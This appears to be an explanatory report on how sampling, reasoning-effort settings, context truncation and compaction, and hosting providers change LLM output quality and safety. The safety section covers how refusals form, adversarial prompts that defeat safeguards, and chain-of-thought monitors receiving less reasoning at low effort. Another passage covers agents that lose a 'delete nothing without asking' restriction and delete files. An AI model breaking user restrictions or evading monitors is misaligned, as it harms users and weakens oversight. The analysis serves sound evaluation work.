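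A higher temperature can also reduce harmful replies. If the compliant word had the higher score, greedy decoding would comply every time, and raising the temperature would add some refusals. Greedy decoding doesn't show how close the decision was. If the refusal leads by only 0.1 points, a greedy test records a refusal on every repeat, but a user at temperature 1 with top-p off would get the compliant answer about 47% of the time. Kaya's comparison of quantised copies has the same limit because it used greedy decoding. It shows which prompts switched between refusal and compliance after quantisation, but is less informative about how often a user with ordinary sampling settings would get a harmful reply.

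Real refusals do not usually depend on one word, particularly in models that reason first. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) looked for the point where four open reasoning models decide whether to refuse, by sampling new continuations from each sentence in the chain of thought. If nearly all the continuations from a sentence end in refusal, the model has in effect decided by then. The patterns carried over between models trained on the outputs of the same teacher model. On this account, an unusual draw matters most before the decision has formed, so sampling could turn a refusal into compliance, or the reverse, at many points in the reasoning.

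### How the effort setting reaches the model

There are several ways to control how much a model thinks. The effort line in gpt-oss's system message works only because the model was trained to respond to it, and it sets no hard limit. A token budget caps the number of tokens the model may use for thinking. Anthropic used to offer a fixed budget for its Claude models but dropped it with Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026).

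Opus 4.7 uses adaptive thinking instead. The model can think at some steps of a task and skip thinking at others, so it may answer a simple question at once and spend its tokens on a harder one. Customers can also influence this with their prompts. Anthropic suggests asking the model to think carefully and step by step if it thinks too little, and asking for a quick response if it thinks too much, though the latter may reduce accuracy on harder steps.

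This advice has changed for newer models. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* reports that Anthropic now suggests reconsidering such "think carefully" lines in chat applications. When Anthropic removed one from a chat product, replies started sooner, with no clear drop in quality.

Claude's effort setting also affects more than thinking. Peter Mühlbacher of FutureSearch, a company that tests models on web research, found that in Claude 4.6 it affected how many tool calls the model made, how thoroughly it cross-checked results and whether it followed instructions in the system prompt. The corresponding settings from OpenAI and Google mainly limit how much the model thinks. Anthropic's *Claude Code effort level and model selection* also explains that effort affects how many files the model reads, which tools it uses and how many steps it takes.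 A customer who switches from another company's model to Claude and keeps the setting on "low" may therefore get less thorough work as well as faster responses.

Changing the effort in the middle of a conversation can also require extra computation. In gpt-oss, the effort line is near the start of the text, so changing it invalidates the cached results for everything after it, and the host has to compute them again. In a September 2026 guide to reducing costs, Anthropic recommends changing Claude's effort when the cache is due for rewriting anyway, for example when the system condenses a long conversation to save space. The Japanese technology site @IT summarised the guide in *AIへの「念のためプロンプト」はもう逆効果 Claudeのトークンを浪費する6つのアンチパターン*.

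Claude Opus 5 let customers turn thinking off at high effort or below, but Opus 5.5 returns an error if they try. Thinking counts towards the output limit, so a program that ran Opus 5 without thinking and with a tight limit may get truncated replies from Opus 5.5, as happened with Qwen3-8B in Verma's test.

### Why "high" has no fixed meaning

Developers decide how much thinking each effort label represents. In an engineering post about Claude Code, Anthropic explains that output generally improves as the model thinks longer. The company picks points along this curve of quality against thinking time to give users a useful range of options, then makes one of them the product's default. Each new model has its own curve, so the points change.

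Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, thinks more than Opus 4.6 at higher effort levels, especially late in long sessions. It also has a new tokeniser, so the same text can come to a different number of tokens. Anthropic says that at low and medium effort it outperforms Opus 4.6 at the same level, sometimes with fewer tokens. Anthropic also added a new level, "xhigh", between "high" and "max" and made it the default in Claude Code. Users who had never picked a level moved to it automatically, and the company advised everyone else to experiment with the new levels rather than carry over an old setting.

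Defaults have since moved in the other direction. Claude Opus 5 runs at high effort unless the customer says otherwise, and Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, runs at medium. As Search Engine Journal points out, a program that never sets the effort will run at medium on the new model without any change to its code. This does not mean it will get worse answers. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched or beat Opus 5 at high effort in coding and knowledge work. (Anthropic had also lowered Claude Code's default in March 2026, after users complained that Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen.)

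Effort labels are also hard to compare between companies. *RT-Safe* (2026), a benchmark of how safely AI agents act in a real-time environment, tested eight models at several effort levels. It warns that "lower", "medium" and "higher" mark positions on each model's own scale, not equal amounts of reasoning. The developer's default was the lower setting for OpenAI's Sol model and the medium setting for the other seven, so comparing the models at their defaults would put Sol at a different point on its scale from the rest.

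An endpoint can also ignore the effort label, as Microsoft's Azure did with gpt-oss. In August 2026, users of Claude Code claimed that the effort labels had changed meaning for some of them during an A/B test, in which a company gives different groups of users different versions of a product. These reports are unconfirmed, and a single user would struggle to check them because a model with adaptive thinking will think less on an easy task even if nobody has changed the setting. A convincing check would run the same tasks many times before and after the supposed change.

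### What effort buys in capability

More reasoning effort can improve results a great deal on hard tasks and do almost nothing on others. Anthropic's own figures, reported by @IT, include examples of both. On the 50 hardest tasks of the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Claude Fable 5 scored 30.9% at max effort, 19.4 points more than at low effort. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, raising Claude Fable 5.1 from xhigh to max effort added half a point, which is within the normal variation between runs.

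Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, found no gain from higher effort on easier work. He ran one mid-tier model on two tasks, three times at each of low, medium and high effort. One task was a piece of code with eight planted faults and 13 hidden tests, and the other was a set of ten maths and counting problems. All 18 runs got full marks.

| Model and task | Change in effort | Change in score | Change in cost or time |
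|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, hardest FrontierCode tasks | low to max | 11.5% to 30.9% | about 3.5 times the cost |
| Fable 5.1, Humanity's Last Exam | xhigh to max | +0.5 points | +46% cost |
| Saxton's model, faulty code | low to high | none | about half as long again |
| Saxton's model, maths and counting | low to high | none | about a third longer |

Saxton argues that extra thinking helps only when a task is "short of thinking". He expected scores on the maths problems to rise with effort, and says that 18 small runs show what can happen, not how often. He also acknowledges that his method is biased, because he could mark only small tasks exactly, and the model could already do those at low effort. Anthropic also recommends testing an application at several effort levels. If the score stays flat as effort rises, the task doesn't need more computation.

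Too much effort can also make results worse. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.7 is more prone to overthinking at max effort, and recommends that level for purposes such as testing the limits of what the model can do. In Fable 5's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic first stated that the model did best at max effort on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. It later corrected this to high effort. Without the correction, anyone trying to reproduce the result would have run the test at the wrong level and might have blamed a lower score on something else.

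A newer model at low effort can match an older one at high effort. On CursorBench 3.2, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 at low effort performed as well as Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. Part of the saving came from a cut in the price of tokens read from the cache, from $1.00 per million for Fable 5 to $0.25 for Fable 5.1, so the difference in cost overstates the difference in computation.

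Changing the prompt can sometimes make up for lower effort or a smaller model. In a customer-support test, Anthropic switched from Opus 4.8 at its default high effort to a smaller model, Sonnet 5, at low effort. Sonnet 5 answered 88.9% of the training examples correctly with its first prompt and 98.9% after Anthropic rewrote the prompt, at the same cost of one cent per ticket. On 14 tickets not used in the rewriting, it scored 90.5%, against 78.6% for the original Opus 4.8 setup, at about a fifth of the cost. The drop from 98.9% to 90.5% suggests that some of the improvement came from fitting the prompt to the training examples, but 14 tickets are too few to tell how much. Still, the results of comparing effort levels with one fixed prompt may depend as much on the prompt as on the effort.

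### Does effort change safety behaviour?

There is good reason to expect more thinking to make a model safer. Developers have trained some models to reason about written safety principles before they respond, a method known as deliberative alignment. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes the hope that reasoning gives a model room to deliberate before it makes a decision that affects safety. If so, lowering the reasoning effort would reduce that room. The early evidence, including OpenAI's January 2025 work on inference-time compute, was mixed. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* sums it up as showing that extra computation can make models more robust to adversarial prompts, but that reasoning models have also brought new kinds of vulnerability.

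*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found a large effect in gpt-oss-120b. It tested harmful requests that the model could recognise only by putting several pieces of information together, sometimes from a long text. Its main measure, the safety ratio, rose with effort at every length of text:

| Text length | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
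| No added text | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| Average over all lengths | 27.0% | 64.6% | 80.4% |

Moving from low to medium effort made a bigger difference than moving from medium to high, although the second step roughly doubled the length of the reasoning. With no added text, the second step gained only one point. At low effort, the model did worst on requests where seeing the harm required a chain of several deductions, and these requests improved most with more reasoning. Switching gpt-oss from its default of medium effort to low, as a customer might do to save time, roughly doubled the share of unsafe results on this test, from 35% to 73%.

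The researchers use reasoning effort to diagnose the failure and do not present it as a defence. They note that a higher setting may help the model correct its own mistakes, change the style of its replies, or make its safety training more likely to take effect. Some failures remained at high effort.

*Strong but Brittle* (2025) found the opposite with adversarial prompts: the gpt-oss models were no more robust at high effort than at low. The type of request may explain the conflict. In the first test, the model failed because it had not worked out what it was being asked to do, and more reasoning helps with that. *Strong but Brittle* used prompts written to defeat the model's safeguards, and some of them exploited the reasoning itself, so a longer chain of thought offered no protection. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it remains a guess because no experiment has compared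 the two types of request under the same conditions. If it is correct, a single score cannot describe a model's safety at high effort, because safety would depend on the type of request.

The effect of reasoning effort can also depend on which levels a researcher compares. In *RT-Safe*, Sol had 36.8 collisions at low effort, which is the default, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at the higher setting. More effort therefore appears to make Sol safer if the higher setting is compared with the default, but less safe if it is compared with medium. The difference between medium and the higher setting could be due to chance, since each model had 36 runs per setting and the gap is small next to the gaps between models, some of which recorded fewer than 20 collisions and others about 80.

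Long thinking may do harm in this kind of test that a chat test would not reveal, because a machine that pauses to reason in real time may act on outdated information. Reasoning effort did not come close to making Sol safe. At medium effort it completed 35 of its 36 tasks (97.2%), but the benchmark counted none of them as safe successes.

Effort may also affect safety by changing how well a model follows an operator's rules. Companies that build products on a model often put restrictions in the system prompt, such as never deleting files without asking. If low effort makes a model less likely to follow such instructions, as Mühlbacher reports for Claude 4.6, an operator who lowers it to save money may weaken those restrictions without changing the prompt. Low effort could also make an agent safer, since an agent that makes fewer tool calls has fewer chances to do damage. Which effect is larger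 probably depends on the task.

Finally, effort changes how much reasoning there is to inspect. Some developers have a person or a second program check a model's chain of thought for signs of deception or harmful plans. In the long-context tests, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning averaged about 1,900 characters at medium effort and 3,900 at high. A model with adaptive thinking may write no reasoning before some of its actions, which leaves a monitor with only the action to judge. The monitor will probably get fewer warnings from an agent at low effort than from the same weights at high effort.

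## What changes when the model sees less of the context?

Extra reasoning can help with later steps of a task only if the model still receives it. A model carries nothing over from one request to the next, so the harness or the host has to resend the conversation each time, and it may send less than the user sees on screen.

Four mechanisms can reduce how much of the context a model sees. They look alike to a user, who notices only that the model has lost track of a plan or ignored an earlier request. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and adds "delete nothing without asking me". The agent reads files until the conversation reaches 40,000 tokens, more than the 32,768 that the host allows. If the host cuts the oldest text (truncation), it removes at least the first 7,232 tokens, including the restriction. If the harness replaces the older text with a summary (compaction), the restriction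 survives only if the summary includes it. If the harness removes the model's earlier reasoning, the restriction stays, but the agent may lose its conclusion that one of the files is the only copy. The fourth mechanism is a host setting a smaller context window than the developer advertises, which makes truncation or compaction necessary sooner.

| Mechanism | What the model loses | Whether the user finds out |
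|---|---|---|
| Smaller window | Nothing, until the conversation outgrows it | Only if the host publishes the limit or returns an error |
| Truncation | The oldest text, in most systems | Often not |
| Compaction | Whatever the summary leaves out | Depends on the product |
| Removed reasoning | Plans and conclusions that never reached a visible reply | Rarely, because many services hide the reasoning anyway |

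### Default limits in local software

Hosts limit the context window mainly to save memory, because the cache of intermediate results grows with every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers, or 128 kibibytes per token at 16 bits per number. A window of 4,096 tokens needs half a gibibyte (GiB) of cache. The model's full window of 131,072 tokens needs 16 GiB, about as much as the weights themselves.

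Ollama sets its default context window according to the computer's graphics memory. Its *Context length* page lists 4,096 tokens for machines with less than 24 GiB, 32,768 for those with 24 to 48 GiB, and 262,144 for those with more. The default can be 64 times larger on a powerful workstation than on a laptop. On the same page, Ollama recommends at least 64,000 tokens for web search, agents and coding tools, which only machines in the top group get by default.

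Ollama's default context length used to be lower and the same for everyone. GitHub user giocomai reported in *Users not warned when input is longer than supported context* that the limit was 2,048 tokens, even for models that supported far more. Ollama later raised the default to 4,096 and, according to its release notes, began scaling it with memory in version 0.15.5. Ollama's FAQ still gives 4,096, so a user who looks up the default may find the wrong number.

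llama.cpp has also become more generous. An older manual from Debian, the Linux distribution, gives its server a default of 4,096 tokens. The 2026 manual, Debian's *llama-server*, has the server take the window from the model file instead. If the machine has too little memory, the server can shrink the window, but not below 4,096. Tools built on llama.cpp may keep the old limit. In Docker Model Runner, another program for running models locally, the default is 4,096 tokens with llama.cpp and the model's maximum with vLLM, according to Docker's *Configuration options*.

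### When the text does not fit

A small window does less harm if the software reports that a request is too long, which Ollama usually has not done. According to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of a course on the program, Ollama drops the oldest messages until the rest fit, keeping system messages where it can, and runs the model on what is left. It returns no error and records the cut only in a detailed log that is off by default. In the case giocomai reported, a log did show the cut, from 8,923 tokens to 2,048. A user who asked for a summary of an 8,923-token report would get a fluent summary of less than a quarter of it.

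According to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), Ollama stopped truncating silently by default on one of its interfaces, which follows the format of OpenAI's Responses API, in version 0.40.16 in November 2026.

The llama.cpp server rejects a prompt that is too long for the context window, but for a time programs that had asked for a streamed reply could miss the rejection, because the server sent the status code for success and put the error in the body of the message. *server : return HTTP 400 if prompt exceeds context length* made it send an error code instead. The server also has an option called context shift, off by default, which discards old text while the model is still writing so that the reply can continue past the end of the window. An operator who turns it on should also set how much of the opening prompt to keep, because the default is none.

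Some hosts cut by relevance instead of age. Cohere, which sells access to its own models, lets customers turn on automatic truncation, so they know that text may be cut. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* explains that the service splits the documents in a request into pieces, ranks them by relevance and drops the least relevant until the text fits. It never drops the last few messages, and it returns an error if they don't fit. Other hosts just publish a limit. The University of Virginia's *Current Limitations* gives 65,536 tokens for the university's own service, and warns that longer requests may fail and that replies may stop mid-sentence.

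### Summaries and missing reasoning

Compaction keeps the gist of a long conversation but loses the exact wording. Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction*, a guide to the college's chat service, explains that each summary preserves decisions, the user's stated preferences and constraints, relevant files and tool results, and the state of the task. Each new summary builds on the last, so a detail that one leaves out will probably be missing from all later ones. The service is unusually open about this process, letting users see how full the context window is, start a compaction themselves, and have summarised messages greyed out.

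Removed reasoning is harder to notice because the missing text often never appeared on the screen. Whether a model keeps its reasoning can depend on which interface a program uses. In May 2026, the programmer Simon Willison moved his command-line tool to OpenAI's newer Responses interface. Willison (2026) explains in *llm 0.32a2* that this lets GPT-5-class models continue reasoning between tool calls, which the older Chat Completions interface did not. Deleting reasoning is sometimes correct, as with gpt-oss once it has given a final answer, but it does damage in the middle of a task, as a fault in Anthropic's Claude Code once showed.

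### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The clearest measurements of these effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes AI benchmarks. The games come without instructions, so a model has to learn the rules from the results of its moves. If the harness drops what the model has learned, the model has to learn it again. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

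In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI ran the public games with its own harness, which kept the reasoning and condensed older history instead of dropping it (compaction). The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens, because the model no longer had to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

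François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

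ARC Prize then ran GPT-6 Astra both ways and published the results in September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which visible notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which compacts long conversations and passes the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. These two features preserve more of what the model has already worked out, without giving it any information about the games.

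| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
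| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. With max effort in both harnesses, the gap is 36 points, and at low effort it is about 80. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences of a point or two within the Provider Adapter column mean little. Gaps this large at every level are unlikely to be chance.

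Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. This is probably because a model that keeps its reasoning has to work out a rule only once, while a model that loses it may have to work it out again at many later moves. Token use and speed fit this explanation. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort level in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter.

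In the Standard harness, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but one guess is that a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies because the harness treats every model the same way. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter harness instead measures how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

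OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals and the real world does not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

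The 62.7% score is better for ranking models, although an identical interface does not disadvantage them all equally. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning left in the conversation, so a harness that removes it may lower their scores more than those of models trained another way. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to how Astra will do in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product, which retains reasoning.

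The harness may matter as much for other companies' models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level in the company's harness, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's test. The company is describing its own product, and its result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better context management.

### Does a fuller window make a model worse?

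These results might suggest that a host should always keep as much text as possible. But a model can do worse with a long text even when all of it fits in the advertised window. A toy version of attention shows one way this can happen. At each step, a model gives every earlier token a share of its attention, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose one token contains the instruction that matters, and its score is higher than that of each of *n* other tokens by a margin *g*. By the softmax formula, its share is

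$$\text{share} = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + n}$$

If the instruction's attention score is 10 higher than every other token's, it gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens and 18% among 100,000. Real models have many attention calculations in each layer and can learn larger score gaps, so the effect on a real reply may be much smaller.

OpenAI says in its July post that running with a fuller window "can slightly impair performance", but gives no figure. Long texts reduced gpt-oss-120b's safety ratio far more, especially at low effort, but the requests in those tests required several deductions, so the results may overstate the decline on simpler requests.

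Newer models do not always handle long texts better. TNW reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra regressed in long-context reasoning despite large gains elsewhere. The serving stack can also cause problems, as when Anthropic mistakenly sent some Claude requests to servers set up for long contexts.

Compaction can therefore help by preserving information that truncation would delete and by shortening the text the model has to search. OpenAI's July test does not separate these benefits, and compaction can also remove important information.

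### Restrictions that disappear

Losing a safety instruction is more serious than losing a puzzle rule, because the agent may keep working without it. Whether an instruction survives truncation depends on where it is. Ollama tries to keep system messages, so an operator's restriction there has some protection. A restriction that a user typed at the start of a long conversation is among the first things Ollama drops. With Cohere's method, age matters less, but a rule in an attached policy document could disappear if the service ranks that passage as irrelevant to the latest question.

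Compaction can also weaken an instruction without deleting it. "Delete nothing without asking me" might become "the user wants the folder tidied carefully", which an agent could reasonably read as permission to delete duplicates. Repeated summaries increase the risk. If, for illustration, each summary had a 98% chance of preserving a restriction, about 82% of restrictions would survive ten summaries. The real rate probably depends on the model, the summary prompt and the wording of the restriction.

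The evidence for this danger is thin compared with the evidence that missing context lowers scores, and it rests mainly on how truncation and compaction work. ARC-AGI-3 cannot measure it, because its games give the model no instructions to lose. A direct test would put the same restriction at different points in a long task, force several compactions, and compare the number of violations with runs in which the whole conversation stayed in the window. It would also need to record whether the restriction was still in the model's context when the agent broke it, since a model can ignore an instruction it can still see.

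Operators can protect the most important rules without waiting for such a test. The harness can reinsert them after every compaction, or block an action such as deleting a file until the user confirms it. The block works even if the instruction is no longer in the model's context.

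## How much do hosting providers of the same open model differ?

A customer who buys access to an open model accepts the host's choices about precision, templates, effort settings and context limits. Hosts' prices and speeds are easy to compare, but comparing the quality of their replies takes many repeated tests. Several groups have run such tests since August 2025. In most of them, the majority of a model's hosts scored within a few points of each other and a few scored far lower. Where the cause of a low score is known, it has more often been a software fault or a tight limit than a deliberate cut in precision.

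### A maths test at eleven hosts

Soon after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested it at eleven hosts on AIME 2025, a competition maths test with 30 problems. It requested high reasoning effort from each host, ran the test 32 times and took the median score. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports the results. Six hosts solved 28 problems (93.3%), Parasail 27, Groq 26, Amazon 25, Microsoft's Azure 24 (80.0%) and CompactifAI 11 (36.7%).

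Azure's low score came from its inference engine. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft confirmed that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. Azure updated the software, and its score rose to 93.3% in the results Artificial Analysis published on 20 August. Ignoring the setting had apparently lowered the score by four problems in 30, although the newer vLLM may have fixed other things too. Customers could not easily have noticed, because a reply at medium effort looks much like one at high effort and is often correct.

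CompactifAI sells compressed versions of open models. The company claimed in a June 2025 press release that these "retain original accuracy" while running 4 to 12 times faster and cutting costs by 50% to 80%. Willison thinks the compression helps explain the score, and a loss of 17 problems out of 30 is hard to reconcile with the company's claim. One possible explanation is that there was little precision left to remove, because OpenAI had already published most of the model's weights at 4.25 bits each. CompactifAI does not appear in the 20 August results.

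Groq also rose to 93.3% in the second set of results, which Artificial Analysis had updated to reflect hosts' fixes. Google Vertex, a new entry, scored 83.3%. Amazon's score fell from 25 problems to 24, a change small enough to be chance, and the company had not explained its score by the time Willison wrote. Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon's Bedrock service also trailed on two other tests, each led by a different host. It was 6.3 points behind the leader on graduate-level science questions and 4.9 behind on following instructions.

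The agreement among the top hosts doesn't rule out a shared fault. Willison believed that most of them ran the latest vLLM, so a fault in vLLM would have lowered their scores together and looked like a limit of the model. Cerebras, which he believed had its own serving stack, also scored 93.3%, which makes a shared fault less likely.

### Moonshot's test of tool calls

A maths test doesn't measure tool calling, where the host's template and parser must both match the format the model learned in training. Moonshot AI ran into this problem with Kimi K2, an open model known for its tool use. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, the company describes K2's performance as "inconsistent across API vendors" and complains that customers had no easy way to check. It therefore published the K2 Vendor Verifier to test for this.

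The verifier sends an endpoint 4,000 requests, each a conversation with a list of tools the model may use. The model can answer in text or call a tool, and a label on the reply, called the finish reason, records which it did. The test compares the endpoint's finish reasons and tool calls with a stored set from Moonshot's official API, according to *k2 verifier*, EvalScope's manual page for an adapted version that uses 2,000 of the requests.

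The main measure is whether the endpoint decides to call a tool on the same requests as the official API. Let TP be the number of requests on which both call a tool, FP the number on which only the endpoint does, and FN the number on which only the official API does. The F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The F1 score leaves out requests on which neither endpoint calls a tool. Moonshot's standard endpoint calls a tool on 1,286 of the 4,000 requests, so a broken endpoint that never called one would still agree with it on 68% of requests, but its F1 score would be zero.

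Even a perfect host would not reach 100%, because the model picks its tokens at random and could either call a tool or not on some requests. If the model always calls a tool on 1,000 of the requests, never does on 2,400, and is equally likely to go either way on the other 600, each run will contain about 1,300 calls. Two runs on the same machine will share about 1,150 of them, for an F1 score of 88%. Moonshot's two official endpoints, standard and Turbo, made 1,286 and 1,301 calls, so they disagreed on at least 15 requests and probably on many more. The fair comparison for a host's score is the score the official API gets against a second run of itself.

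The second measure, the schema check, needs no such allowance. Each tool comes with a schema, a description of the arguments it accepts. If a weather tool requires the name of a city, a call without one fails the check. Neither of Moonshot's endpoints had any failures.

Early differences between hosts were far too large for random sampling to explain. Durner cites figures for Kimi K2 in which similarity to the official service was as much as 38 percentage points lower at some hosts. For a version of DeepSeek V3.1, another open model, the largest gap was 19 points.

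### Three faults that cost Kimi K2 most of its tool calls

A gap that large can arise with unmodified weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes testing Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 on vLLM 0.11.0 with the verifier. The first run produced 218 valid tool calls, about a sixth of the official number.

| Endpoint | Tool calls | Valid | Failed the schema check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, standard | 1,286 | 1,286 | 0 |
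| Moonshot, Turbo | 1,301 | 1,301 | 0 |
| vLLM, first run | 248 | 218 | 30 |
| vLLM, after fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 | 318 |

Most of the missing calls were never attempted, because the model tried to make only 248. Even if all 248 had matched calls by the official API, the F1 score would have been at most about 32%.

The largest fault was that the prompt ended right after the user's message, without opening the assistant's message, so the model carried on the conversation as plain text. vLLM uses an option named `add_generation_prompt` to make a chat template add that opening. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template function only the options that the function explicitly declares. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all for extra options, so vLLM dropped it without an error.

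The engineer found the cause by applying the template separately and sending the finished text to a lower-level vLLM interface that does no templating, which eliminated most of the failures. Moonshot then declared the option in a configuration file that comes with the weights, and the engineer proposed a change to vLLM so that it would recognise standard options.

The next fault appeared in conversations where the assistant had already called a tool without writing any text. The history recorded that message's text as an empty string, but vLLM turned it into a list with one empty item when converting messages to a standard internal form. Kimi's template could handle only strings, so it copied the list into the prompt as `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`, where there should have been nothing. Moonshot changed the template to accept both strings and lists.

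Finally, vLLM discarded some good tool calls. Kimi gives each call an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, with the tool's name between the dot and the colon, but it sometimes wrote `search:2` instead. vLLM's parser looked for the name after the dot, so when there was no dot, it raised an error and discarded the whole call. Moonshot's engineers explained that the model tends to copy identifiers from earlier in the conversation, so a history from another system with labels like `search:0` can cause this mistake. Fixing the prompts made the wrong identifiers less common, and the engineer also proposed a less strict parser.

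None of these faults involved the weights or the arithmetic, and ordinary monitoring for failed requests would have missed them. In both the first and final runs, 3,997 of 4,000 requests completed.

Moonshot also made the fix outside the weights, by updating the template files distributed with them. A host that had downloaded the model before the update therefore kept a faulty template with the same weights. vLLM advises using copies from after a particular update to each model's files.

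### What the official API adds

After the fixes, the copy on vLLM made 1,007 valid calls according to the final results table, though the post's text gives 971, perhaps from an earlier run. Its F1 score was 83.57%. The published precision and recall imply that it shared about 1,086 calls with the official baseline, made about 239 that the official API did not, and missed about 188. Given how much two runs of one endpoint can differ, that F1 score may be close to the best a host can do.

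About 24% of the calls failed the schema check, compared with 12% in the first run and none at Moonshot. The engineer found that the model sometimes called a tool that was not available in the current request, such as an image generator that appeared earlier in the conversation.

Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding so that the model can only call tools offered in the current request. The API also renames every tool-call identifier in the history to the official format before the model reads it, which removes the cause of the parser errors. Customers don't see either of these steps. vLLM had no equivalent of the Enforcer at the time, but Moonshot's engineers were working with the vLLM team to add one.

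Whether a host is faithful depends on whether it is compared with the official API or with the weights alone. A company could load the published weights, follow the published template exactly and still fail thousands of times more often than the official service, which relies partly on software that does not come with the weights. That host falls short of the official API, but it arguably reproduces the model's own behavior more accurately, since the model does invent unavailable tools when nothing stops it.

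Moonshot has since broadened its checks. After it fixed the misuse of sampling settings, it noticed a stark gap between its own API and an outside host's on LiveBench, a general benchmark, and further testing of hosts showed that such gaps were widespread. Kimi worries that users who cannot tell a weak model from a faulty deployment will lose trust in open models altogether. The Kimi Vendor Verifier therefore aims each of its tests at a different part of the serving stack:

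- OCRBench, which asks the model to read text in images, is a five-minute check that image input works at all.
- MMMU Pro, a set of questions about pictures and diagrams, tests how the host prepares images for the model.
- AIME 2025 produces very long replies, which bring out cache bugs and damage from quantisation that short tests miss.
- The tool-call test carries over the F1 score and the schema check from the K2 verifier.
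- SWE-Bench has the model fix faults in real software. Moonshot has not published its version because the test needs a special isolated environment.

A full run took about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. A host could do that before launching a model but would struggle to repeat it after every software update. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their stacks before release, and promises a public leaderboard.

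Moonshot has a commercial interest in the results, because its API competes with the hosts it grades. It cites a test by Andon Labs, an outside company, that also found the official API much better at tool calls. But customers who want a judgement from someone who does not sell access to the model need a source other than Moonshot.

### Scoring endpoints against a reference copy

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis began publishing a regular comparison of this kind, the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which scores each endpoint as a percentage of a reference deployment that the company runs itself (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The reference uses the official weights and the developer's recommended precision and serving instructions, and Artificial Analysis publishes the full commands. For gpt-oss-120b, the reference runs on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs with the SGLang engine and keeps the weights in the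 low-precision format in which OpenAI released them.

Each endpoint takes three tests, which count equally:

| Test | Questions | Repeats | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, tool calling | 500 | 3 | Bad parsing of tools, limits on their number |
| Humanity's Last Exam, hard academic questions | 250 | 10 | Output limits, reduced effort, low precision |
| AA-LCR, questions on about 100,000 tokens of documents | 25 | 10 | Small context windows, truncation, empty replies |

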